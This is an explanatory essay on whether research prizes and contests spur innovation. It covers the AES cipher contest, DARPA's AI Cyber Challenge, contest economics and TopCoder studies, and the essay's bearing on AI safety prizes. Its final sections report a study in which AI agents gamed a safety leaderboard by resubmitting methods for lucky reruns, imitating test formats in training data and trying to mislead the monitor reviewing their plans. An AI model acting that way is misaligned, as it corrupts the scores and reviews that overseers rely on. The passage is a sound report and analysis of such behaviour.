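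Probably some of the lost citations went to the winners, but not all. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2014) found in *Matthew* that appointment gave the winners' earlier papers only a small, short-lived boost, which Grant puts at 12% in *The HHMI Bump*. In the data, a winner's paper averaged roughly ten citations a year, so a 12% rise would add about one, while its 13 or so neighbours in the sample together lost two or three a year.

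Reschke and colleagues suspect that other scientists began to see the subject as belonging to the winner. Later papers on the same narrow subject cited the neighbours about 21% less, while other papers cited them only about 5% less. The papers that did cite the neighbours also shared fewer keywords with them than before. If this explanation is right, a prize for one approach to a problem could lead other researchers to leave that approach to the winner.

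This result can be true alongside Jin and colleagues' finding that prizewinning topics attract extra newcomers, because the two studies measured different things. Reschke and colleagues followed old papers in very small areas, averaging about 126 related papers each, whereas Jin and colleagues counted all the new work on a topic. Newcomers could enter the topic, cite the winner, skip the older papers nearby and choose a question some distance from the winner's. The topic would then grow while the older papers closest to the winner's work were cited less.

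The effect on neighbours also depended on how established the field was. When the economists split fields by journal prestige, neighbours in the upper half lost about 17% of their citations, while those in the lower half gained about 12%, with the clearest gains in the bottom 20% to 30%. Outsiders apparently take a major award in an obscure field as a sign that the whole subject is respectable, but once they already believe that, they use it mainly to decide whom to read. An alignment award might therefore start to hurt the winner's neighbours as the field becomes established.

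Prizes may also add little because they go to people who already have plenty of recognition, and whose work is unlikely to depend on winning another. Kudymowa and colleagues report that Ma and Uzzi (2018) followed almost 11,000 winners of more than 3,000 scientific prizes over a century. Prizes multiplied over that time but became increasingly concentrated within a small, closely connected elite. According to *The missing Nobels*, a survey of prestigious scientific prizes, 64% of the winners studied had received more than one.

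These results are about recognition prizes, and an open contest with anonymous judging might spread its rewards more widely. Concentrating rewards is also not always harmful. *The missing Nobels* points out that awards may direct attention and resources towards more valuable work, in which case science gains even though the neighbours lose. Citation counts cannot show whether awards had this effect.

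### From "unproven" to "ineffective"

Reviewers sympathetic to prizes largely agree with sceptics that the evidence is thin. Williams wrote in 2012 of "a very small evidence base". Ten years later Kudymowa and colleagues found only one study that established a causal effect of inducement prizes on innovation output, the one on English farm machinery. In 2026 Challenge Works still reported "a lack of robust empirical evidence". Sponsors had already shifted towards inducement prizes without that evidence. In a set of 219 large prizes that Kudymowa and colleagues cite, inducement prizes made up 3% of total value before 1991 and 78% between 1991 and 2007.

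Part of the reason is that economists spent decades comparing prizes with patents, even though sponsors were offering prizes alongside patents. Prizes also differ so much that a result about one may not apply to another. Researchers without a comparison group often relied on historical case studies, including some that Khan criticizes.

However, a shortage of studies is not evidence that prizes have no effect. The claim that most prizewinning work would have happened anyway needs evidence just as much as the advocates' claims do. Khan shows that inventors were working on longitude and margarine before anyone offered the prizes she discusses, but she does not show when they would have finished without those prizes. She concludes that "the jury is still out" on whether prizes induced invention and raised productivity.

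The historical record also contains favourable results from the kind of award she criticises. Moser and Nicholas (2013), as Challenge Works reports, studied the Crystal Palace exhibition of 1851 and found that patenting rose by 40% in technologies that won medals, compared with entries that did not. As with scientific prizes, the judges may have picked subjects that were about to take off. But if exhibition juries were as haphazard as Khan says, they can't have been very good at this, and the medals come closer to a random experiment. Her criticism of the judges therefore makes this result harder to dismiss. (It would not help if the medals went to wealthy exhibitors who could also afford more patents.)

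Tom Nicholas also studied prizes in Japan in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Khan herself notes that he found an increase in patents and large spillovers of technical knowledge. Kudymowa and colleagues add that the increase appeared only in the less technologically developed parts of the country, and that the estimates were imprecise.

Kudymowa and colleagues considered Khan's arguments at length and still had medium confidence that prizes can spur innovation. They accept that sponsors should avoid prizes where the market already gives people enough reason to invent, but not that the losers' spending is simply wasted, since entrants may learn from the attempt or sell what they develop.

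The sceptics' evidence does not show that most prizes fail, and a sponsor can reasonably judge a prize by whether it is likely to do more than a grant of the same size. Challenge Works observes that many of the same measurement problems affect other ways of funding innovation, so a sponsor who demanded proof that its money led to work that would not have happened otherwise might have to give up some grants as well. In 2012 Williams urged government agencies to run field experiments on prizes, but by 2026 Challenge Works could report only that some small experiments were starting to appear.

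## The case that results spread only where someone is ready to adopt them

Advocates and sceptics of prizes mostly argue about whether a prize makes people do work that they would not have done otherwise. A third view is that a contest changes an industry only when an organisation with influence over everyday practice is ready to adopt the result. This might be a standards body that will write the winning design into its rules, a buyer that will pay for it, or the volunteers who maintain a widely used program.

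Several people have argued for parts of this claim. Smid (2021), in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, explains that the organisers of the American government's contest to choose that standard involved outside cryptographers from the start, hoping they would accept the result. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, argue that organisers of software-security contests should work out with maintainers, while designing the contest, how the winning tools will reach them. Neither paper makes the claim about contests in general. The general claim combines their arguments with a few well-documented cases, not all of which support it.

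### From open call to worldwide standard

A cipher scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. From 1977 the American government's standard cipher was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), whose 56-bit key allowed about 72 quadrillion possible keys. By 1998 that was too few to be secure, and a purpose-built machine found a key in 56 hours.

The government had already tried to introduce a successor in 1993. It kept the cipher's design secret and included a way for officials with a court order to read messages. A researcher found a flaw in this mechanism the next year, manufacturers doubted that foreign customers would buy products containing it, and demand stayed low. Smid, who was responsible for the next attempt at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), took this as proof that a standard designed inside government would struggle to win acceptance.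 NIST could not force anyone to use its standards, and for many years even federal agencies could waive them.

In January 1997 NIST announced a contest for an Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) and asked the public what the new cipher should do. It issued the formal call in September. Entrants had to publish a complete cipher that worked with keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits, and to give up royalties if they won. NIST offered no prize money, but the winner would have the honour of designing a government standard, and people who analysed the entries would get material for papers and dissertations.

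By the June 1998 deadline, NIST had received 21 packages, of which 15 were complete. They came from ten countries. According to IEEE's *First Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) Candidate Conference*, NIST accepted them without testing their strength. It left much of that testing to the world's cryptographers, many of whom had entered ciphers of their own.

*Status Report on the First Round* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 1999) lists major attacks on five of the 15 candidates, and designers of rival ciphers helped develop at least three of them. Three members of the team behind Twofish, an American entry, showed that some keys of FROG, a Costa Rican cipher, were weak. Lars Knudsen, a designer of Serpent, and Vincent Rijmen, a designer of the Belgian entry Rijndael, attacked the Australian LOKI97. Their method needed about 2<sup>56</sup> messages whose contents the attacker knew, whereas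 trying every 128-bit key would take up to 2<sup>128</sup> attempts. Designers of Serpent and Twofish also helped attack MAGENTA, from Deutsche Telekom. NIST dropped all five ciphers, which were also among the slowest.

Entrants also tested stronger candidates by attacking versions with fewer rounds. A round is one pass of scrambling the data, and an attack that works on 6 rounds may fail on 10. Rijndael used 10 rounds and the best known attack broke 6, so it had 66% more rounds than anyone could break. Serpent used 32 rounds and the best known attack broke 15, a margin of 113%. Eli Biham, another of Serpent's designers, had formally proposed comparing the candidates by such margins, though other entrants disputed how he calculated them. The Twofish team measured every candidate's speed on various processors, and NIST used those figures too.

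Serpent and Twofish lost to Rijndael, but their designers had eliminated weak ciphers and supplied some of the measurements NIST used to judge the rest. A private panel choosing among the same 15 designs might have picked the same winner, but the sponsor would have had much less evidence that it was safe. Because the contest was open, future users knew that some of the world's best cryptographers had the opportunity and a motive to break Rijndael, and had failed.

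The losers' opinion also helped. At a conference in Rome in March 1999, NIST asked attendees which ciphers should advance, and 77 people favored Rijndael while one did not. The five most popular ciphers became the finalists. A year later in New York, a representative of each finalist named the cipher they would choose other than their own. Four chose Rijndael, provided it used more rounds, and Rijndael's representative, Rijmen, chose RC6, an American cipher. NIST selected Rijndael in October 2000, without adding rounds, and published it as the standard in November 2001.

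*The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996-2017* (Leech, Ferris and Scott, 2018) reports that in 2002 Congress ended federal agencies' right to waive the government's security standards, so agencies had to follow them. Other rules from about the same time required hospitals, banks and card processors to encrypt sensitive data. These organisations did not have to use AES, but they looked to industry standards for guidance, and the bodies that wrote those standards often built on NIST's. The groups responsible for Wi-Fi and for secure web connections both adopted AES. NIST's testing programme validated 45 products or components that used AES in 2002 and 1,057 in 2018.

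Even with all this support, adoption was slow. Private organisations that Leech and colleagues surveyed first used AES in their data centres in 2010, on average, and finished switching in 2014. Many could keep using Triple DES, which applies the old cipher three times and which NIST still allowed. Even with an adopter ready, organisations that switched still had to pay to replace equipment that worked.

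NIST has since reused the method. In 2007 it began a contest for a hash function, which condenses a file into a short fingerprint, and that contest led to a standard in 2015. In 2016 it started another for post-quantum cryptography, meaning methods that should withstand attacks from quantum computers. It accepted 69 candidates in 2017 and had narrowed them to seven finalists and eight alternates by June 2021. This time it wanted several winners, and it published the first three standards in August 2024.

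### What the $250 billion estimate measures

In 2018 NIST announced that AES had produced an economic benefit of at least $250 billion over about 20 years. The figure comes from a study by Leech and colleagues, which NIST commissioned. They asked users and makers of encryption products what they would have spent without AES, for instance on slower processing, making incompatible systems work together and additional security breaches.

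Of the 169 people who replied, only 74 gave enough figures for the economists to calculate a benefit directly. From these the economists estimated $8.8 billion for all 169, then scaled that up to the respondents' industries. More than 96% of the total is therefore attributed to organisations that never answered the survey. Bruce Schneier, a member of the Twofish team, wrote that he had no idea how to begin assessing the study's quality, as Financial Cryptography (2018) reports. The most cautious estimate counts only the 74 and still comes to $29 of benefit for every dollar NIST spent on the programme.

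Whichever figure is right, it includes benefits that did not depend on the contest. Leech and colleagues compared the real world with one in which NIST did nothing and industry was split between different ciphers until about 2005. Their estimate therefore includes the value of a single standard and of the laboratories that check whether products follow it. NIST could have provided both by choosing an existing cipher without a contest.

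### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the military research agency behind the driverless-car race, ran its AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Teams built AI systems to find and patch security flaws, without human help, in open-source software, which anyone may use and inspect and which much of the world's infrastructure depends on. DARPA (2024) chose seven finalists from 42 entrants and awarded them $2 million each.

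For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real programs and let the systems run for about 143 hours. Together, the systems found 54 of the flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37% and patched 25%. The top three teams in the final won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

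The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA initially counted 18, with patches for 11, and CyberScoop noted that all 11 patches were for Java programs and none for C programs. Zhang and colleagues, who had the full competition records, later counted 25 flaws in ten projects, with patches for 12. The organisers arranged for the projects' maintainers to receive the details privately, so even maintainers who had never entered the contest got useful information from it.

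It has been harder to get maintainers to use the systems themselves, though DARPA planned for this. Its previous similar contest, held from 2014 to 2016, used simplified programs on an artificial computer architecture, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the paper by this contest's winning team. This time DARPA chose real software, required the finalists to publish their code, and offered another $1.4 million to teams that integrated their technology into software for critical infrastructure. All seven finalists released their systems.

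A year after the final, most of these systems were largely unusable outside the teams that built them. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) explained in August that each depended on the competition's cloud infrastructure, which no longer exists. A slide in OpenSSF's *OSS-CRS* (2026) describes the published code as "largely unmaintained". Cost is another obstacle. Zhang and colleagues note that the finalists had budgets of hundreds of dollars for each challenge, while a small team of maintainers needs something cheap that runs on one machine. Trail of Bits, which came second, did release a reworked version of its system that it considers suitable for individuals.

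Maintainers would also have to check the output. Zhang and colleagues found that about 16% of the winning system's patches and 21% of the runner-up's were wrong. Wrong patches often stopped a program from crashing without correcting the underlying fault, or subtly changed what the program did. A busy volunteer may reasonably decide that reviewing the systems' patches takes more time than it saves.

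The winners, Team Atlanta, have tried to close the gap with OSS-CRS, a common framework for running different teams' systems. Georgia Tech's *From Competition to Community* presents it as a way to extend the breakthrough beyond the competition. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has taken on the project and plans to help check reports and patches before they reach maintainers. OpenSSF says Team Atlanta has used the framework to find 25 flaws in 16 projects, including the programming language PHP. According to a summary on daily.dev, FuzzingBrain, which came fourth and won no money in the final, found another 62 flaws in 26 projects.

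These results are substantial, and they show that a losing system can remain useful. But Team Atlanta got them by running its own tools, and neither figure shows that maintainers routinely use such a system. OpenSSF had advised the organisers during the contest, but nobody had committed to keeping the winning systems running once DARPA's infrastructure was gone. NIST, by contrast, had said from the start that it would make the winning cipher a standard.

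### Promising to buy the product

A sponsor can also line up a buyer before the product exists, through an advance market commitment. Suppose a device would cost $5 million to develop and $1,000 a unit to make. If a buyer promises to take 10,000 units at $2,000 each, the developer can expect a profit of $5 million, but only by delivering all 10,000. A $6 million prize for a working prototype would leave the developer with a profit of about $1 million and no reason to open a factory.

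The best-known trial involved vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2009 donors committed $1.5 billion to top up the price manufacturers received for supplying poor countries. Kudymowa and colleagues consider the outcomes promising but list several criticisms. One estimate put the cost at $4,722 per child saved, which is poor value compared with other vaccination programmes. Critics also pointed to supply shortages, a lack of competition among manufacturers, and no incentive to pass the technology to producers in developing countries.

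Another criticism is that the pilot did not speed up research. A suitable vaccine already existed, so the money went towards the capacity to supply it. The pilot is evidence that a committed buyer can help spread a finished product, but Kudymowa and colleagues found that nobody had yet tested whether such a commitment would lead to a new product. This makes the pilot a limited guide for sponsors in AI safety, where the product usually still has to be invented.

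Delaney thinks the most promising subject for an AI safety prize is hardware and software for verifying how people use AI chips, because a sponsor can specify its requirements in technical detail. One example is the proposed commitment to buy devices that block training, which draws on an idea from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Delaney also suggests a simpler alternative, a prize for a prototype that meets targets for cost and quality.

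Poor countries wanted the vaccine but could not afford it, whereas the owner of a data centre would lose business by installing a device that prevents training. A sponsor might therefore pay for thousands of devices that nobody installs. Owners would probably install them only if a law or an international agreement required it. Since governments can hardly require equipment that nobody makes, the commitment to buy the devices could still be worthwhile if it made such an agreement practical sooner.

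### Would adoption have come without a contest?

The history of DES suggests that a cipher might spread without a contest. IBM designed DES, the National Security Agency influenced the design, and the government made it a standard without anything like the contest that later chose its replacement. By the early 1990s DES was protecting bank transfers around the world. Because DES was failing and new laws required encryption, American organisations would surely have moved to another cipher eventually. The contest could change, at most, which cipher they chose, how soon they moved and how many countries joined them.

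NIST's AES contest probably did affect which ciphers industry used. Leech and colleagues asked people in the industry what would have happened without AES. About 71% expected different groups to have settled on different ciphers, and only 19% expected one alternative to have won everywhere. These are guesses about events two decades earlier, from people who had grown used to AES. The closest thing to a natural replacement was Camellia, a similar Japanese cipher that appeared in 2000 and became an international standard in 2005. But some American experts told Leech and colleagues that Camellia would not have existed without NIST's contest.

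The failed cipher of 1993 is weak evidence that AES needed an open contest to be widely adopted. The same government backed both, and hardly anyone wanted the earlier cipher, but it came with a means for officials to read users' messages. That gave customers good reason to avoid it, however the government had chosen the design.

The objection is stronger for the AI Cyber Challenge. Zhang and colleagues tried ordinary tools on the 63 planted flaws. Fuzzing, an established technique that runs a program on many varied inputs to make it fail, found 34 of them. Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial general-purpose coding agent, correctly patched 33 when the researchers gave it a triggering input and the resulting crash report for each flaw. The contest's conditions were harder, and the finalists patched 16 flaws that neither Claude Code nor a second, simpler agent could. Still, tools whose development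 depended little or not at all on the prize money could find about half of the flaws and, under the easier conditions, patch about half.

By early 2026, newer general models such as Claude Mythos Preview had become very good at finding and repairing flaws. Zhang and colleagues think the contest's ways of combining AI with conventional tools will remain useful as models improve. That may be true, but if most maintainers end up relying on a commercial AI model for automatic patching, they will have adopted little that came from the contest.

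Organisations are most ready to adopt something when they badly need it, which is also when they are most likely to find a solution with or without a contest. It is also easy to call an adopter "ready" once it has adopted. To make the claim testable, a sponsor would have to name the adopter in advance and record what it had promised to do. NIST meets this condition at least for its promise of a standard, though Congress tightened the duty to use the standard only after the contest. The AI Cyber Challenge had many partners but no named organisation that had agreed to run the winning systems. In AI safety, the obvious adopters to name are the companies that sponsor red-teaming competitions, whose system cards sometimes report the results.

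### Four questions that separate the three views

A prize may increase the total amount of safety work or only redirect it. If prizes can shift whole fields, the total should rise, partly through the work of people who never enter. If they mostly pay for work already under way, researchers will relabel existing projects or drop work on neighbouring problems to compete. Someone who thinks adoption is the main constraint could accept either possibility, because thousands of additional hours achieve little if nobody uses the results.

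An advocate would also expect many losing entrants to stay in the field with new skills and collaborators, as the participants in the driverless-car race apparently did, while a sceptic would expect most to accept the loss and return to their previous work. The AES contest suggests that the rules matter, since NIST gave entrants a reason to publish attacks that were valuable whether or not their own ciphers won.

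A method can be published without spreading. All seven finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge released their code, yet a year later few outsiders could run it. Better evidence of spread would be unaffiliated researchers building on a method from a contest, especially one from a losing entry. If they do so without help from a standards body, a buyer or a maintainer, the claim that results need a ready adopter is too strong.

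The hardest question is whether companies change what they do. If adoption depends on readiness, the companies that change should mainly be those that had set aside engineers, money or a place in their release process before the results came in. Competitors that had not should change much less. A sceptic would expect an AI company to adopt only the tests and defences it already had a commercial reason to develop, while an advocate would expect attention and competition to influence even companies that had no part in the contest.

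## How competition changes the effort of those who enter

A prize increases the total amount of safety work only if it leads somebody to work harder or longer, and entrants are the most likely to do so. Their effort depends on the number and strength of their rivals and on what the judges measure. Economists have a simple model of these choices, and data from programming contests can test parts of it.

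### What each entrant spends

In the model economists use most often, named after Gordon Tullock, an entrant's chance of winning equals their share of everyone's total effort. Someone who puts in 30 hours out of a total of 100 has a 30% chance. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026) defines an entrant's payoff as the value of the prize multiplied by that chance, minus the cost of the effort, which the entrant bears whether they win or lose. Economists then look for an equilibrium, a set of efforts at which nobody could do better by changing only their own.

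Suppose the prize is V dollars, an entrant spends x dollars on effort, and all the others together spend Y. The entrant's chance of winning is x/(x + Y), so its expected gain is V·x/(x + Y) − x. An extra dollar raises the chance of winning by Y/(x + Y)², so it is worth spending more until V·Y/(x + Y)² falls to 1. With n identical entrants, Y is (n − 1)x, and each spends V(n − 1)/n².

With a $100,000 prize and two entrants, each spends $25,000, has an even chance of winning, and expects a net gain of $25,000. If one of them raised their spending to $35,000, their chance would rise to 58%, but their expected gain would fall to about $23,300. Cutting their spending to $15,000 would reduce the expected gain even more. With ten entrants, each spends $9,000 and expects a gain of only $1,000. If it also cost $1,000 to read the rules and set up the equipment, the tenth entrant would just break even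 and an eleventh would stay away.

Adding entrants therefore lowers each person's effort but raises the total, from $50,000 with two entrants to $90,000 with ten. In this model the total never exceeds the prize. The much heavier spending on the Ansari X Prize fits the model only if the prize value V also includes the contracts and reputation at stake. People may also overspend. In laboratory experiments on auctions where every bidder pays, which closely resemble contests, bids often add up to far more than the prize.

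With ten entrants, the nine losers supply $81,000 of the $90,000 worth of work. A sponsor who uses only the winning entry benefits from $9,000 worth, less than if it had invited two people. Most of the value to everyone else therefore depends on what happens to the losing work. If the losers repeat one another's attempts, as Wright's theory suggests they may, and then discard the results, most of the effort is wasted. If they publish their work, which depends partly on the contest's rules, or go on to use what they learned, the losing entries could be worth more than the winning one.

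### When entrants expect to lose

Entrants are rarely identical. Suppose one of two entrants pays $4 for each unit of effort that costs the other $1, perhaps because they lack experience or have to rent computers. If both had the lower cost, each would supply 25,000 units. With unequal costs, the stronger entrant supplies 16,000 units and the weaker one 4,000, so total effort falls from 50,000 units to 20,000. Both spend $16,000, but the stronger entrant wins 80% of the time.

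Part of this drop comes from the higher cost of effort rather than rivalry. Two entrants who both had the higher cost would supply 6,250 units each. When a weaker and a stronger entrant compete, each supplies 36% less effort than it would against an equal. Economists call this the discouragement effect. The weaker entrant sees little point in trying hard, so the stronger one can win comfortably without trying hard either.

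A sponsor with two strong entrants, two weak ones and two prizes of $100,000 would get 62,500 units of effort by pairing the strong entrants with each other and the weak ones with each other, but only 40,000 from two mixed pairs. This is an argument for separate divisions for beginners. In a contest with several rounds, an entrant can also become discouraged and give up when an equally strong rival takes an early lead by luck. A public leaderboard could discourage entrants in this way in a safety contest that runs for months. But theorists disagree about how far the discouragement effect extends beyond simple models, so the practical case for divisions depends on evidence from real contests.

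### Why more entrants can still produce a better winner

If each person works less hard as the number of entrants grows, a sponsor who wants one excellent answer might do best to invite very few people. In some economic models, the ideal number is two. Yet sponsors usually let anyone enter, and they have good reason to when nobody knows which approach will work, because each extra entrant is another chance of finding one that does. Economists call this the parallel path effect.

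Suppose each $1,000 of effort adds one point to an entry's quality, and luck in the choice of approach adds anything from zero to some maximum, with every value equally likely. On average, the best of two such draws reaches two-thirds of the maximum, and the best of ten reaches ten-elevenths. On a routine problem, where luck adds at most 30 points, two entrants spending $25,000 each produce a best entry of about 45, and ten spending $9,000 each produce one of about 36. On a very uncertain problem, where luck can add 120 points, the two produce about 105 and the ten about 118. (This takes the spending from the earlier example as given. In reality, the amount of luck involved would also affect how hard people try.)

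*Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2008) combined the two effects in a single model. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) then tested the trade-off using records from TopCoder, a company that runs programming competitions. In its regular contests, entrants had 75 minutes to solve three problems, and software scored their answers for correctness and speed. TopCoder split the entrants, usually several hundred, into online rooms of up to 20. Everyone in a division got the same problems but competed mainly against people in their own room.

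The number of people in a room varied largely by accident, since entrants did not arrive in multiples of 20 and some did not turn up. The economists could therefore compare people working on the same problem in rooms of different sizes, after allowing for differences in skill. They had 9,661 observations covering 645 problems between 2001 and 2007.

Each additional rival lowered the average score in a room by about 4.6 points, from an average of 283. Going from 15 people to 20 would lower the average by about 23 points, or 8%. The drop was almost the same in scores from before the stage where entrants could gain points by finding errors in one another's code, so having more people looking for mistakes explains little of it. The drop was also at least as large in contests that offered no money, where people competed for rankings that employers such as Google took seriously. More rivals may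 therefore also discourage entrants in a safety contest that offers only prestige.

The best score in each room fell by an average of 0.9 points per extra rival, which the economists could not distinguish from zero. The effect depended on the kind of problem. Each extra rival lowered the best score by about 5.5 points on problems that drew on a single area of knowledge, but raised it by about 2.2 points on problems that combined several. One single-area problem asked how many playing cards could form a bridge over the edge of a table, and 82% of the 264 answers were correct. A problem about passing and shooting in basketball needed geometry, graph theory and other mathematics, and 47 of the 338 people who opened it solved it.

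Many alignment problems are more like the basketball problem, because researchers disagree even about how to approach them. That favours open entry, but a 75-minute puzzle is very different from a research project. Nearly all the rooms held 15 to 20 people, so the results are also weak evidence about a contest that grows from two teams to ten, or from 20 to 500. Whether a problem spans several areas is also only a rough guide to how uncertain it is.

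### Rivals affect weak and strong entrants differently

Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015), in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, looked more closely at who gives up. They studied 755 TopCoder contests with cash prizes from 2005 to 2007, when the company randomly assigned competitors to rooms. TopCoder had rated the skill of each of the 2,775 competitors from past results. The economists estimated how scores changed when a room grew from 17 people to 19.

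The weakest contestants barely reacted to room size, since they had almost no chance of a prize either way. People in the middle did worse in larger rooms, where they faced more rivals of about their own ability. The best did better, because they could normally win without great effort but had to work harder to stay ahead of more rivals. Only about 5% of the observations came from people skilled enough to respond this way.

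They also used a model fitted to these data to simulate larger changes. When a simulated room grew from 14 people to 25 with the same prizes, the average score fell by 41 points and the top score rose by 386, or about 35 points for each added rival. The fall in the average roughly agrees with the 2011 study, but that study measured actual top scores and found no overall increase. Its direct measurement is more trustworthy, because the simulation extends beyond the room sizes in the data and may describe the most able contestants better than the winner of an ordinary room.

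The effect of a much stronger rival has been easier to see in sport. Boudreau and colleagues cite studies that found competitors perform worse against a "superstar", including one of professional golfers in tournaments with Tiger Woods. A famous research group that announces its entry into an alignment contest might discourage other good teams in the same way.

Separate divisions would help some entrants. In the simulations, splitting contestants into four divisions by ability raised scores for the best people in the lowest division by up to 268 points and for the best people in the highest by about 1,500. But scores fell among people near the bottom of each division, who no longer faced competition from weaker contestants. Contestants may also dislike being sorted. TopCoder once assigned contestants to rooms by rating, but members objected, and by 2004 it had changed to random assignment.

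### One large prize or several smaller ones

A sponsor who worries about discouragement might share the money among more winners. Graff Zivin and Lyons (2021), in *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*, tested this in a weekend contest they ran with the biotechnology company Thermo Fisher in Baja California, Mexico. The 184 participants competed alone or in teams, for a total of 132 entrants. They had 54 hours to design software that would help small clinics and laboratories access expensive medical equipment.

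After registration closed, the economists randomly assigned half of the entrants to compete for a single prize of $15,000. The other half competed for ten prizes totaling the same amount, from $6,000 for first place down to $600 each for fifth through tenth. The $15,000 was about 79% of a Mexican software developer's annual income, according to an earlier version of the paper (Graff Zivin and Lyons, 2020).

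The single prize did not reduce the share of people who finished. Of those competing for it, 33.3% submitted a project, compared with 30.3% of those competing for the shared prizes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Judges who did not know which group a project came from ranked the single-prize entries higher for novelty (3.21 against 2.61). Entrants who get nothing for second place may have more reason to try something unusual. But in a survey before the results came out, most people in both groups, including the eventual winner of the $15,000, said they would rather have had the shared prizes.

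The novelty result comes from only 42 projects, and the two groups did not differ significantly in overall quality or in any of the other four categories. Teams submitted more often when there was a single prize, but with only 39 teams, this could also be chance. A bigger limitation for an AI safety sponsor is that people signed up before they knew how the money would be divided, so the experiment doesn't show whether a single prize discourages people from entering. It may discourage those who need an income.

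### People who enter because someone pays them to try

Advocates of a large alignment prize hope to attract newcomers, who may be less suited to the work than people who volunteer. If so, a bigger field would add little of use. *Can Innovators be Created?* (Graff Zivin and Lyons, 2018) examined this possibility in an experiment at the University of California, San Diego. In a contest, engineering and computer science students had more than three months to design an app that helps people fall asleep. The top three entries won $5,000, $2,000 and $1,000.

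At first, 103 students signed up. The economists then offered a $100 gift card to 1,000 randomly chosen students who had not, and 87 of them joined. To keep the comparison fair, the first 103 students received the same card, but learned about it only after signing up. The students who joined for the card had slightly lower grades on average, and fewer of them were taking the most relevant degrees.

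The students whom the $100 offer brought in did about as well as the volunteers, with 8.1% submitting a project against 9.6% of the volunteers. A random half of all the students also received a series of encouraging emails, which on average made no difference to whether they submitted a project.

This is a hopeful result for sponsors, but it rests on only 17 submissions, so the paid recruits' true submission rate could be anywhere from almost zero to far above the volunteers'. Among students with below-average grades, those who joined for the card did much worse than those who had volunteered. These volunteers were the most successful group, perhaps because they knew something about their abilities that their grades did not show. A sponsor would probably do better to invite promising people individually than to pay everyone to sign up.

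More than 90% of the students who signed up submitted nothing. The gift cards for the 87 recruits cost $8,700 and led to about seven submissions, or roughly $1,200 each.

### Work that nobody scores

Even when a prize makes people work harder, it may draw effort away from other valuable work, an effect called effort crowding. Suppose a researcher divides a 40-hour week equally between improving a model's score on a safety test and looking for dangerous behaviour that the test misses. Each doubling of the hours on either task brings the same benefit, so it makes sense to divide time in proportion to the rewards. If a prize then triples the reward for the test score, the researcher will increase the time spent on the test from 20 hours to 30 and cut the time spent looking for what it misses from 20 hours to 10, without working any longer in total.

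Even if the prize persuades the researcher to work longer hours, the search for other dangers can still lose time. If the researcher works 48 hours a week and spends 36 of them on the test, 12 are left for the search, eight fewer than before.

Entrants may also raise their score without achieving what it is meant to measure. Delaney warns that if a large prize has bad conditions for winning, people "will Goodhart you", a reference to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people have a reason to aim at it. Expert judges can recognise some tricks that would score well under a formula, but they take more time, and entrants may learn to write what the judges like.

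Recent experiments with AI agents show what gaming a safety score looks like. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. These included deception, obeying prompt injections and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, train the model with it for about half an hour, and receive a score on a shared leaderboard.

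The researchers flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping that random variation would raise its score. In ten, it built training data that imitated the format of a test, and in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. Some cases involved more than one trick. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on a leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. The true rate may be higher, since the monitor could have missed some cases. The agents were not trying especially hard to hide their cheating, and people competing for $100,000 would have a stronger motive to do so.

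A leaderboard can mislead even when everyone is honest. Suppose 150 methods are equally good, but random error typically moves each score up or down by about two points. The method in first place would then appear about five points better than it is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their best scores have this bias, because they took the highest of roughly 150 scores for each behaviour.

The evaluators built several protections into the scoring that a contest organiser could copy. Each behaviour had three to five tests, and the score was the geometric mean of the results, which drops to zero if a method fails to improve any one of them. With an ordinary average, a method could close 90% of the gap on two tests, do nothing on a third and still score 60%. The evaluators also kept one test secret and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability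 to follow instructions. Using a variety of tests mattered because when agents aimed at a single test, the improvement did not carry over to others.

None of this protects work that has no test. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that alignment research includes many vague tasks that are hard to check, so a programme could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. A contest with a precise score can avoid some arguments about who won by leaving out these tasks, which may be where additional effort is most valuable.

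### When AI agents can do the scored work

Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 recruited researchers, who had an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety and had all written a paper on at least one of the ten behaviours. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they produced 30 ideas covering seven behaviours. Chen's team then implemented the ideas and scored them in the same way as the agents' methods.

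The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. On three of the seven, no human idea both improved the safety score and passed the check on general ability. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's deception score and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%. The improvements persisted on the secret tests and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

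The comparison favoured the agents in that they could test a method, see the score and try again, whereas each person had to submit an idea without seeing any results. Researchers in a real contest would have weeks to experiment and AI tools to help them. But an agent costs about $4 an hour, not counting the computers that train the model, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, and one person's eight hours cost $1,200. Even if people could match the agents given enough time, few sponsors would want to pay for that time.

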